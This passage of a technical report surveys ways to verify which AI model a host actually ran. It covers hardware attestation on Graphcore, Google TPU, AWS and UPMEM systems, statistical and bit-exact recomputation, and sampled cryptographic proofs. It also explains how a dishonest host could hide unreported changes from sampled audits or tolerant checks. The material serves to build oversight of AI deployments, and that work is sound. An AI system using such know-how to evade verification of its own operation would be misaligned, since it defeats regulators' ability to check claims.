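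Bridging extends the processor's TEE to accelerators that lack these features. This works either because the hardware lets only that TEE reach the accelerator or because the whole virtual machine counts as the TEE. The paper calls this approach "not airtight" because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, which threatens secrecy. For identifying a model, the main weakness is that the accelerator provides no signed evidence of its own.

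Native support doesn't establish which model ran either, because the same program inside a TEE may load different models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note.

### Graphcore's self-attesting processor

The clearest example of native support outside GPUs is an experimental version of Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers at Microsoft and Graphcore built the necessary hardware into the GC200, a chip with 1,472 small cores and about 900 megabytes of memory spread among them. The added hardware takes up less than 1% of the chip.

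The root of trust is a separate microcontroller on the same circuit board. When it first starts up, it generates a random secret that never leaves it, so even the manufacturer doesn't know the secret. It then derives its signing key in stages:

$$c = f(s, m_1), \qquad k = f(c, m_2)$$

Here s is the secret, m₁ is the measurement of the software that starts the microcontroller, m₂ is the measurement of the firmware that manages the TEE, and f is a function that derives a new secret from its two inputs. The signing key comes from k, so changing either piece of software gives the microcontroller a different key, and it can't sign as the old version.

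Before a job begins, the microcontroller switches the IPU into a trusted mode. The host can then no longer read or change the chip's memory or settings, and leaving this mode requires a reset that wipes the memory. The microcontroller signs a report covering the chip's settings, the participants' identities and a manifest describing the job. The participants check the report and then release their decryption keys, and the chip decrypts the program and data as they arrive. The host server's processor only relays encrypted files and messages, so it doesn't need a TEE, unlike in Nvidia's design.

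It is also easier to show which calculation took place on an IPU than on a GPU. Host software sends a GPU commands as the work proceeds, but Graphcore's compiler fixes every calculation and data transfer in advance, so a hash of the compiled program covers the whole sequence of steps. In the design, the cores hash the program as they load it, and the microcontroller compares the result with the manifest.

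The weights arrive separately, as an encrypted data stream. The encryption lets the chip detect any change made to the weights after the key holder encrypted them. That is enough for a company protecting its own model, but a regulator would still have to find out which weights the key holder encrypted.

The working prototype fell short of the design. Its cores did not hash the program after decrypting it, so the program was not compared with the manifest. It used only one of the two IPUs on the board. The links between IPUs, and between the microcontroller and the IPU, were open to physical attack. Vaswani and colleagues say that a later chip could fix this by encrypting the links between IPUs and moving the root of trust onto the chip.

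They tested the prototype by training three image-recognition networks of different sizes. Protection added 58% to the running time for the smallest network but only 3% for the largest, which took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089. Almost all the extra time went on setting up and closing down the TEE, so it makes up a smaller share of longer jobs. They did not test inference, but they expect the design to support it directly for a small, stable group of users, and to need an additional trusted server to receive and re-encrypt requests for a service with many changing users.

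There is little sign that the extensions became a product. Vaswani and colleagues tested them on a non-production board, using a chip designed in 2020, and wrote that significant work remained before production. Wang and colleagues count Graphcore among the manufacturers that have deployed complete attestation, but the only Graphcore device in their survey is this prototype. The prototype does show that an AI chip other than a GPU can attest itself without help from a processor's TEE.

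### Google's hardened TPU platform

Google uses TPUs in Private AI Compute, a service that handles requests from phones that need a larger Gemini model than the phone can run. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), CPUs protected by AMD's TEE receive and route each request, and a "hardened TPU platform" runs the model.

Google says the platform has privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical TEE", which is a weaker claim than saying it is one. Only attested software can run there, and administrators can't open a command line on the machines. Attestation covers the software from the first code that can be changed up to the operating system, and its root of trust is based on Google's Titan security chip. Google doesn't describe any report signed by the TPU itself, so from this description the TPU is closer to a chip attested by its machine than to one that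 attests itself.

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review its Private AI Compute service. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) explain how a phone comes to trust a server. The phone has a built-in public key, and Google's central key store holds the matching private key. The store uses the private key only for a server that has a token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns work across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The other servers in the chain also use Borg Prime tokens to recognise one another. The phone therefore relies on Google's systems to check the machines, and Google calls this attestation "internal-facing".

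The review took 100 person-days, of which 21 went to the overall architecture, 64 to selected components and 15 to the public summary. Reviewers examined the TPU platform as part of the architecture but not in detail. The detailed work covered the encrypted connections, the server that receives requests, the relay that hides users' internet addresses, the log of approved software, crash reports and the limits on outgoing data. The review excluded the AMD-based computing platform and the phone apps.

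Anderson and colleagues reported 11 findings, rating three medium risk, four low and four informational. Two of the medium-risk findings were flaws that could let an attacker overload the software. The third was that the timing of requests might, under certain conditions, reveal who had sent them. The review was about privacy, and none of the findings concerned which model had answered.

They found strong protection against a rogue employee, but Google as a whole could still make Borg Prime approve an altered server. They consider some such power unavoidable because Google designs and builds the hardware that processes the data. A regulator checking Google's own claims would be relying on Google for the chip, the root of trust and the decision that a machine had passed.

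Google adds a server program's hash to a public ledger before the program handles requests. But the reviewers found that only Google and auditors it gave access to could check whether the running components were the approved ones. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the log left out some configuration files that affect security. Google's description mentions hashes of programs but not of model weights, so even a complete check of the ledger might not identify which version of Gemini ran. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

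### Amazon's instance attestation

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out its Trainium chips as part of virtual machines, which it calls instances. It offers attestation for an instance as a whole, and its description of this attestation mentions accelerators in general but not Trainium. According to AWS, a customer can prove to anyone that an instance is running only trusted software, drivers and boot processes. The customer starts the instance from a prepared disk image whose measurements are known in advance. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores measurements and signs reports about them, then provides the evidence.

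These measurements include the drivers, which Nvidia's GPU report leaves out. But AWS doesn't describe any report signed by the accelerator or list model weights among the measured items. The arrangement resembles the form of bridging in which the whole virtual machine counts as the TEE.

The root of trust belongs to Amazon, because the TPM is part of the Nitro System, a set of cards, a security chip and a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) that AWS designed. AWS says that its staff have no way to access a customer's instance or the data a customer sends to an accelerator. It has put this commitment in its service terms and says that the system has been independently affirmed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also mention a third-party check of these controls, and note that such restrictions are generally hard for outsiders to verify.

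A signature from AWS is more useful when another company is making the claim. If an AI company rents AWS instances and says that it runs model M on them, it can't produce the signature without AWS. If AWS hosts the model itself, it is vouching for its own machines.

### Processing-in-memory without a root of trust

Processing-in-memory is harder to attest than any of these chips because the commercial hardware lacks almost all the features attestation needs. UPMEM's memory modules have no encryption engine, no protected storage for keys and no means of attestation. The server controls each module's small processors through a set of registers called the control interface. Anyone who controls the server's operating system can use this interface to load programs, start them and read their data.

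A confidential virtual machine has no standard way to extend its protection to UPMEM's modules. TDISP and the related Intel and AMD standards protect devices connected over PCIe or a similar link called CXL, and they require the device to identify itself and agree on encryption keys. UPMEM's modules fit into ordinary memory slots, communicate over the memory bus, and don't implement these protocols.

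Choudhari, van Rissenbeck and Rossow, in *Memclave*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, fill this gap with software on unmodified UPMEM modules. They use the server's TPM as the root of trust, and the protection works as follows:

1. When the server starts, the TPM records a hash of a small hypervisor.
2. The hypervisor takes away the operating system's access to the control interface. From then on, it passes along only a short list of permitted commands.
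3. The hypervisor installs a loader on each memory processor, and the TPM records the loader's hash as well. The memory processor generates a secret key and keeps it in registers that users' programs can't reach.
4. The client sends a nonce and receives a signed report from the TPM. It compares the hashes of the firmware, start-up software, hypervisor and loader with the values it expects.
5. The client agrees on a session key with each memory processor and sends its program in encrypted pieces. The loader checks that each piece is authentic and contains no forbidden instructions, and then runs it.

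A memory processor reads and writes its own memory directly while it runs, and the hypervisor can't monitor or control this. The loader therefore has to enforce the rules on the memory processor. It also keeps one client's program from reaching another client's keys and data.

Loading a 16-kilobyte test program took 8 milliseconds without protection, 108 milliseconds with authentication, and 120 milliseconds with both authentication and encryption. Authentication takes most of this time because UPMEM's simple processors are slow at the multiplications it requires. Agreeing on a session key takes 13.6 seconds per memory processor, but happens only once per session.

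Choudhari and colleagues also ran a multilayer perceptron, a neural network made of matrix multiplications with a simple function between them. When layers were at least 4,096 units wide, each took at most 1.5 times as long on protected modules as on unprotected ones. Smaller layers slowed down much more, because the fixed delay of going through the hypervisor was longer than the calculation itself. At a width of 1,024, the unprotected modules were about eight times faster than the protected ones, which were no faster than the server's ordinary processor.

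The figure of 1.5 does not include the time needed to decrypt data, because the test encrypted the program but not the data sent after it had loaded. When a memory processor has to decrypt data as it reads, its speed falls from about 140 megabytes per second to 15. Reading the 63 megabytes available to each processor would then take about four seconds instead of half a second. Choudhari and colleagues did not test a language model, but one whose weights stayed encrypted in memory would slow down severely, because it reads its weights again for every token. A host with public weights might not need to encrypt them.

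Memclave cannot prove that the memory chips are genuine. The TPM attests to the server's software and to the loader that the hypervisor installed, but the memory module has no secret key to identify itself. A counterfeit module that behaved correctly during these steps could pass. Choudhari and colleagues exclude counterfeit and malicious hardware from their threat model, as well as physical attacks on the memory bus. These exclusions matter most to a regulator checking a company that owns its modules.

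The TPM's report also doesn't identify the client's program or weights. The client knows what it sent because it holds the session key, but if the client is an AI company renting the modules, its claim is the one that needs checking. The report would show a regulator that the machine runs only programs its clients have authenticated, but not which model the AI company loaded.

Choudhari and colleagues argue that the same approach could work on Samsung's processing-in-memory products, which also have a command path that a hypervisor could control. They implemented it only on UPMEM's modules.

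**Designs with new memory hardware.** Two earlier proposals, SE-PIM and PIM-Enclave, add encryption engines and access-control circuits to the memory itself. This avoids much of the slow cryptography in software, but both designs exist only in simulation, and no module on the market has the necessary hardware.

**Designs that leave the memory untrusted.** SecNDP, from 2021, and a 2025 design by Ghinani, Zhang and Sadredini take the opposite approach and assume that the memory may be dishonest. The processor disguises the data before the memory works on it. In the simplest form of this technique, called secret sharing, the processor picks random numbers r and splits an input x into r and x − r. Matrix multiplication allows the two parts to be handled separately:

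$$Wx = Wr + W(x - r)$$

The memory receives only x − r, which looks random, and multiplies it by the weights W. The processor can compute Wr in advance and add it to the memory's result to get the true answer, Wx. In both designs, the processor can also check the memory's results on linear steps like this one, so it can catch a wrong answer even from a counterfeit module.

The checks don't cover the non-linear steps between matrix multiplications. The 2025 design handles those with a more computationally intensive cryptographic method that keeps the data secret but doesn't verify the memory's calculations. Frequent exchanges between processor and memory also offset some of the time that processing-in-memory is meant to save. Still, these designs can provide evidence about most of a neural network's arithmetic without attestation from the chip, because the processor checks the results directly.

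## Checking a model by recomputation or cryptographic proof

A verifier who has the claimed model's weights can check an answer without a signed attestation report from the chip by running the model again on the same input and comparing the results. This method is known as recomputation. Alternatively, the host can supply a cryptographic proof that the answer follows from weights it committed to earlier, so the verifier doesn't have to run the model. Rounding complicates both methods, but because they test the calculation itself, they can expose an adapter or a second model that an attestation report would miss.

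### Why two honest runs can disagree

Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show with three 16-bit numbers how rounding makes a floating-point total depend on the order of the additions:

$$(65504 + (-65504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1$$

$$65504 + ((-65504) + 1) = 65504 + (-65504) = 0$$

In the second line, the inner sum should be −65,503. The format can't represent that number, so the chip rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

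One matrix multiplication in a language model adds up thousands of products, and different chips group them differently. Badash and colleagues worked out how the matrix units in Nvidia's GPUs add 16 products to a running total. Ampere chips, such as the A100, combine the total with the first eight products and then add the other eight. Hopper chips, such as the H100, add everything in one step and keep one more bit while doing so. Two machines can therefore run identical weights correctly and still get results that differ in the last bits.

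The usual 16-bit formats make this worse. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the order of addition changes totals in both 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and that the 16-bit format is more sensitive to it. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) attributes the problem to storage, because software rounds values to 16 bits between steps and the errors build up from layer to layer until an answer changes. The two explanations are compatible, since a tiny difference in a 32-bit total can change the rounded value by a whole 16-bit step.

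Most such differences don't change the text the user sees. At temperature zero, the last bits affect which token is chosen only when two tokens are nearly tied for the top score. But if one token changes, every later token depends on it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them on a server that handled several at once. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some 512-token answers matched completely. Once a token differed, most pairs of answers stopped matching almost immediately.

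The runs in that experiment differed in batch size, the number of requests that the GPU processes together. Batch size affects which routine the software chooses, and so the order of the additions. The user can't see the batch size, but nothing random happened inside the chip, so repeating a run with the same batch size would produce the same bits.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) distinguishes these repeatable differences from true randomness, which comes from atomic additions. In an atomic addition, many parts of the chip add to one total in whatever order they finish, and that order changes from run to run with memory delays, clock speed and other conditions. A verifier with the right records can reproduce a difference caused by batch size, but no list of settings will reproduce the order of atomic additions.

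A host can also use routines that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that one such rewrite reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. Gond and colleagues measured a much larger loss on a server with 11 requests, where making one of them repeatable slowed the whole batch from 931 to 415 tokens per second. The slowdown depends heavily on engineering, though. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the fixed-order routines in its V4 models. LLM-42 instead generates tokens at full speed, reruns them in groups of fixed size, and replaces any that differ. More than half of the requests needed no replacement.

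### DiFR: accepting small differences

*DiFR*, short for divergence from reference (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a host and a verifier disagree by more than rounding can explain, since even an honest host will disagree slightly with the verifier. The method has two versions.

**Token-DiFR** compares the words. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total:

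$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Here ℓᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is a random number that the software generates from a starting value called a seed. If the host and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same random numbers, so an honest host's totals differ from the verifier's only through rounding. The verifier feeds the host's finished text through its own copy of the model. At each position it finds the token it would have chosen, t̂, and compares it with the host's token, t:

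$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_t$$

The gap δ is zero if the tokens match, small if rounding has reversed a near tie, and large if the verifier's copy would hardly ever produce the token. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from machines it knows are running the claimed model. Because the text already exists, the verifier can process all its positions in parallel, which often gives three to five times the throughput of generating it.

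**Activation-DiFR** compares the model's internal values, called activations. For each token, the host multiplies a list of several thousand activations by a random matrix that both parties know, and sends the few numbers that result as a fingerprint. The verifier calculates its own fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. Random compression roughly preserves distances, so the verifier can detect a changed calculation even when both parties get the same token.

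The activation version doesn't need a shared seed, but the host has to modify its software to record the fingerprints. It also doesn't check how the tokens were chosen, so a correct fingerprint shows that the claimed model processed the text but doesn't show that the model generated it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested both versions on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. For each model, they collected about a million tokens from each of nine setups. The honest setups differed in their GPUs, how the model was split among them, and the serving software. Each faulty setup changed one thing, such as the precision of the weights, the temperature or the seed. The researchers used half of the data to set thresholds and the other half to test them.

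The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. AUC is the probability that a group of tokens from a faulty setup looks more suspicious than a group from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The last column is a stricter score that considers only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms. The attention cache stores earlier tokens' intermediate results for attention to reuse.

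| Change | Version | Tokens | AUC | AUC, at most 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Token | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| 4-bit weights | Token | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit attention cache | Token | 3,000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 8-bit attention cache | Token | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Token | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |
| 4-bit weights | Activation | 2 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
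| 8-bit attention cache | Activation | 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

A token's activations provide far more information about the model than the token itself, because a slightly altered model often produces more than 95% of the same tokens as the original. The fingerprints are also small. When an A100 served the 30-billion-weight model and an H200 checked it, 7.25 bytes per token were enough to detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999. When H200s did both, about 0.3 bytes per token were enough.

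The results depend on which setups the verifier treats as honest. With the 30-billion-weight model, one ordinary serving program differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest group. The small temperature change was hard to detect because the remaining honest setups also varied. When host and verifier used the same GPU type, software and number of GPUs, the change could be detected from a few thousand tokens. A verifier who accepts many kinds of chip therefore has to tolerate larger differences and may miss real changes.

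Both versions need the model's weights. An outsider can therefore check a host that serves an open model, but only the developer, or someone the developer trusts with the weights, can check a host that serves a closed model. The token version also needs the host to accept a seed and disclose how it chooses tokens. At temperature zero it needs neither, but then the test covers only temperature-zero requests, and a host could treat those differently. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up serving in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

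### Seeking exact agreement

Any tolerance leaves a dishonest host some room to hide unreported work. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore looked for conditions under which a rerun matches to the last bit. The experiments used unmodified serving software on rented Nvidia GPUs, and repeated runs were identical when the following stayed fixed:

- the GPU product
- the exact weights, in the format that the host serves
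- the way the host divides the model among GPUs
- the versions of the numerical software, including any custom routines
- the batch size at every step

Most of these stay constant while a service runs. The batch size changes, but the host can record it as one integer per step. If a step mixes prompts being read with answers being written, the host must also record which is which and how long each one is. The content of the other requests never affected the result.

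Separate cards of the same product gave identical results. Cankaya compared two versions of the A100 from different cloud companies and found that their results matched bit for bit, so small manufacturing variations don't matter. Two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 also matched one another. The A100 and A40 did not match, though both belong to Nvidia's Ampere family, so a verifier needs to know more than the chip's family. Software versions can matter just as much. Updating CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100, but moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed internal values by 1–5%.

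The exception was routines that use atomic additions. Kimi K2 Thinking gave varying results under fixed conditions, and Cankaya traced this to the routine that unpacks its 4-bit weights. The cause was clear with Qwen3 8B, where one compressed version of the weights gave identical results under the serving program's usual routine but varying results under an older one that uses atomic additions. Most current serving routines avoid atomic additions.

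A verifier can check more when results agree exactly. When Cankaya reran an A100's work on an H100, changing the quantization format produced a difference more than 20 times the normal difference between the two chips. The effects of changing the batch size or the number of GPUs sharing the model could not be distinguished from that normal difference. On matching hardware, a verifier may be able to detect those changes too by comparing the bits.

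**Rerunning on the same GPU.** *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens et al., 2026) describes a commercial service built on exact reruns. The host fixes the GPU type, software and random seed, signs hashes of the request and answer, and publishes an encrypted record. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the result, which makes a committee rerun the request inside TEEs on the same type of GPU. If fewer than two-thirds of its members get the same bytes, the host loses money it has deposited.

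All 10,000 runs matched in tests with 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines. No runs matched between an A100 and an H100, although the scores differed by only about one part in ten million. Faulty memory also caused mismatches until the engineers turned on error correction. Alves and colleagues report that their fixed-order routines keep 95–98% of the speed of Nvidia's own library, so runs can be made repeatable with little loss of speed. However, the verifier must own or rent the same kind of chip.

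Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces an Nvidia GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. It copies the order in which the matrix units add, how the software divides up each multiplication, and the GPU's approximations of functions such as exponentials. Cankaya recorded one approximation's output for every possible 32-bit input, which produced a 4-gigabyte table.

The program matched every value in the tested parts of Qwen3 4B on the A100, H100, L40 and L40S when the GPUs used an open Nvidia library. It also reproduced a full pass through all 36 layers for the A100. With Nvidia's closed library, which standard software uses, one mismatch remained, for a 100-token input on the H100. The library selected an undocumented routine, and 38% of the values in one step differed from the program's.

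Emulation is slow, but a verifier can check a random sample of answers. If a host misreports a fraction p of its records and the verifier checks k of them, the probability of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of catching a host that misreports one record in a thousand, however many answers the host serves. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do the raw arithmetic for 3,200 average-length requests in a day if the model uses 100 billion weights per token. Imitating the GPU's rounding would require at least ten times as many processors.

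Hawkeye supports the idea with separate experiments, in which Badash and colleagues fed the matrix units numbers chosen to cancel one another and checked whether a much smaller number survived. This revealed which products the chip adds first, how many bits it keeps and when it discards the rest. Their simulator then reproduced 100,000 random small matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, in three number formats, and also handled 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. They did not connect the simulator to a complete model, so the evidence for whole models comes from Cankaya.

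One of their examples doesn't fit the rest of their account. They report a short sum that gives 0.0020 on an A100 and 0 on an L40S, but later say that the L40S's family adds in the same pattern as the A100's. Cankaya also found that the two chips give different results when running a whole model, although the software may have chosen different routines for each chip.

**Getting identical results on different chips.** A host can instead use software that produces the same bits on several kinds of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) fixes the order of addition based only on the size of the multiplication. The linear layers, which multiply by the weight matrices, then gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU. The system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than the best earlier solution.

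In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe RepOps, a library that produces identical bits on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. They built it so that outsiders could check the training of a small language model step by step, and they accept some loss of speed. Where chips behave differently, RepOps makes all of them follow the least capable one. Apple's GPUs, for example, treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do so too. Their results show that different makers' chips can agree exactly, provided the host runs such software from the start.

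### What outputs reveal about the hardware

If each chip rounds numbers differently, a verifier may be able to tell which chip produced an output. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of doing this in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*. They searched for inputs so close to the boundary between two answers that different chips would give different answers. They also trained a classifier on the bits of the models' output scores.

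A verifier who knew the model could identify the GPU with 83.9–100% accuracy, but the best results without that knowledge were up to three times better than guessing. The boundary method worked for image models but was unsuitable for language models, so for those the verifier needs the scores as well as the text.

Some chips leave the same pattern. For image models, neither method could separate Nvidia's RTX 8000 from its RTX 2080 Ti, which do the calculations identically. Cankaya's matching results on the H100 and H200 suggest that these two would be equally hard to tell apart. The classifier can also recognise only the platforms in its training data. Recognising a chip doesn't identify the model, so the method is more useful for checking a host's claims about its hardware and number format, which a verifier needs for an exact rerun.

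### Proving that an answer follows from committed weights

With recomputation, the verifier needs the weights and enough computing power to run the model. A cryptographic proof avoids both requirements. The host first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them as a hash does but also lets the host prove facts about them later.

A simple test for matrix multiplication shows how a short check can cover a large calculation. Suppose the host claims that multiplying weights W by inputs X gives Y. After the host has fixed Y, the verifier picks a random row of numbers, r, and checks whether

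$$rY = (rW)X$$

Multiplying by a single row takes much less work than repeating the whole multiplication. If Y is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the host couldn't predict r.

The verifier needs W to run this test. In a proof system, a series of random questions reduces the claim about the whole multiplication to a claim about a single value, and the host shows that this value agrees with its commitments. For steps that aren't multiplications, the host can prove that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true, so a company could use one to keep its weights secret.

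These systems use exact whole-number arithmetic. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that the host must therefore convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. The proof then covers the converted model rather than the calculation a GPU normally performs. They consider this acceptable for inference but not for training, and propose a system that would check the GPU's own 16-bit arithmetic. They estimate that a working version would take about 36 months to build.

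The computation required has limited these proofs to small models or very short outputs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. A model makes one pass for each token it generates, and Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days.

**Proving a sample.** *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces the work of proving a calculation by proving only part of it. The model is divided into chunks, and the host commits to the values that pass between them before a random draw decides which chunks it must prove. The host always proves the chunks connected to the prompt and the answer, so that it can't attach the proof to a different text.

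In September 2026, they reported a run of Llama-2-70B, divided into 163 chunks, on a server with 2 terabytes of memory. It took the following times:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Prepare the model and commit to its weights, once per model | 5.4 hours |
| Run the whole-number model and record its values | 13.5 hours |
| Commit to the values between chunks and prove five chunks | 21 minutes |
| Verify the proof, without the weights | 46 seconds |

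Each recorded inference therefore takes about 13.9 hours, even though the model was set up to handle at most eight tokens. The proof is 4.34 MiB. Running the whole-number model with slow, largely unoptimised software takes nearly all of that time, so faster software could shorten it a great deal. Lim and Yong made only one run at this size and did not try to prove all 163 chunks.

For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, a partial proof covering seven of 47 chunks took 277 seconds, and a complete proof took 1,256 seconds. Proving several requests together also saves time, because most of the work depends on the weights and not on the text. Twelve short requests took 182 seconds to prove together, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds separately.

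**What the sample leaves unchecked.** Of the five chunks proved for Llama-2-70B, two were the fixed ones at the ends and three came from the other 161. If b of those 161 chunks are false and the verifier samples s, the probability of finding at least one false chunk is

$$p = 1 - \binom{161-b}{s} \bigg/ \binom{161}{s}$$

If one of the 161 chunks is false, sampling three chunks has a 1.9% chance of catching it, and sampling 20 has a 12.4% chance. A record from a different model would be false almost everywhere, so even three samples would almost certainly expose it, but a change confined to one part of the model would usually escape. The commitments prevent the host from changing its record later, but they don't show that the unproved parts were correct when the host committed to them.

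Repeated audits help if each one uses a fresh draw and the same fault is present every time. Lim and Yong calculate that 37 audits would give a 50% chance of catching a single false chunk, and 160 would give 95%. Requests proved together share one draw, so they count as one audit. The draw must also come from outside the host, after the host has made its commitments, because a host that could influence the draw could avoid detection. The measured runs lacked this protection and used test settings that would not be secure in a real service. The prototype is not zero-knowledge, so its proofs may reveal something about the weights.

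Even a complete proof would cover only the whole-number version of the model. In Lim and Yong's tests on TinyLlama, that version chose the same next token as the floating-point original at about 85% of 334,705 positions. They have no such figure for Llama-2-70B. If a host answered users from an ordinary GPU and later ran the whole-number version to make a proof, the two answers could easily differ, and the proof would cover only the later run. This gap matters more than Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest when the goal is to check which model served a user.

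### What each method needs from the chip

Statistical tests require the least from the chip, since its results only have to be close to the reference. Exact methods need repeatable results, which noisy analog chips can't produce. Emulation also requires knowledge of the chip's arithmetic. Nvidia doesn't fully document its matrix units, but researchers could work out the details by running their own test programs on them. Outsiders can't do this with a chip they can reach only through a hosted model.

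| Method | The chip must provide | The verifier needs | Hardware in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Results close to the reference | Weights, a second machine, and a shared seed or temperature zero | A100, H200 and five hosted services |
| Activation-DiFR | Results close to the reference, and access to activations | Weights and a second machine | A100, H200 |
| Exact rerun (Alves and colleagues; Cankaya) | Repeatable results | Weights, the host's settings and a matching chip | Nvidia GPUs |
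| Emulation (Cankaya) | Repeatable results and known arithmetic | Weights, the host's settings and an ordinary processor | A100, H100, L40, L40S |
| RepOps (Donaghy and colleagues) | Arithmetic that software can force into a common order | Weights and any supported chip | Nvidia and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors |
| Sampled proof (Lim and Yong) | An exact record of the whole-number calculation | The commitments and the proof, but no weights or second run | Ordinary processors, plus an Nvidia GPU to run the smaller model |

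The verifier of a sampled proof doesn't need to know which chip produced the record, so in principle any accelerator with exact whole-number arithmetic would work. But software can still introduce variation. When Lim and Yong repeated runs of their whole-number TinyLlama on an Nvidia GPU, four of 20 comparisons showed differences, which they attribute to floating-point operations that remained in the GPU software.

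**Evidence from TPUs, Trainium, Groq and Cerebras.** The clearest evidence from outside GPUs is a small test in DiFR. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to five companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B and compared about 500,000 tokens from each with a 16-bit reference copy of the model. Two of the companies, Groq and Cerebras, serve open models on accelerators they design themselves.

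Groq's answers fell between the reference and a version with an 8-bit attention cache, which fits Groq's advertised precision of nearly 16 bits. A statistical check can therefore give a sensible result even when the host and verifier use very different chips. Cerebras's answers differed more from the reference. Cerebras used an older prompt format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap, but the researchers did not separate that effect from the chip's rounding or other settings. They also lacked known honest answers from either company's hardware, so the test can't show how much difference those chips normally produce.

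The exact methods have not been tested in a comparable way. Cankaya expects the principles to apply to other hardware and notes that researchers have already profiled AMD's matrix units, but the experiments cover only Nvidia hardware. Badash and colleagues leave other manufacturers' chips to future work. Zhang and colleagues mention that customers can rent Groq and Cerebras hardware, but they tried to identify only GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues do not list TPUs or Trainium among the chips RepOps supports. None of these studies reports recomputation on a TPU or Trainium chip, or a bit-for-bit match on Groq or Cerebras hardware.

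## Analog and neuromorphic chips, whose weights vary

On the digital chips discussed so far, a weight is a stored number that stays the same until software overwrites it. On an analog chip, the stored value differs slightly from the number in the model's file and changes as the chip ages. Some neuromorphic chips also adjust their own weights while they run. A verifier therefore has to find out which weights such a chip holds before determining which model ran.

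### How an analog array multiplies, and where errors enter

An analog array stores a table of weights as conductances and multiplies by letting currents add up along each column. Because the rest of the machine works with digital numbers, a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each input into an electrical signal for one row, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns each column's current back into a number. A conductance can't be negative, so designers often represent a weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices.

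One array holds only a small part of a language model. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulate arrays with 512 rows and 512 columns. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights would fill 64 of them. Each array converts its partial result to digital form, and digital circuits add the results. Digital circuits usually also handle the parts of attention that multiply one token's numbers by another's, because those numbers change with every request.

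Errors enter at five points:

- **Input conversion.** A DAC has a fixed range and a fixed number of levels, so it rounds the inputs and cuts off very large ones.
- **Programming.** The chip sets a conductance by sending a pulse, reading the result and correcting it, but a small error remains at the end.
- **Drift.** Conductances change after programming. In phase-change memory, which stores a weight in the structure of a tiny piece of material, they fall over time.
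- **Read noise.** Fluctuations in the devices and circuits make the current slightly different at each reading.
- **Output conversion.** Precise ADCs take up a lot of space and energy, so designers tend to use ones with few bits, which round the results coarsely.

Together, these errors can severely reduce the accuracy of a model that hasn't been prepared for them. Karfakis and Gupta simulated Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, on resistive memory with 6-bit ADCs. One day after programming, its average score on four multiple-choice tests had fallen from 74.4% to 27.0%, close to what random guessing would score.

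### One small multiplication with noisy weights

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, describe the error in each stored weight with a bell curve:

$$\tilde{\theta}_{ij} = \theta_{ij} + \Delta\theta_{ij}, \qquad \Delta\theta_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\ (k|\theta_{ij}| + b)^2\right)$$

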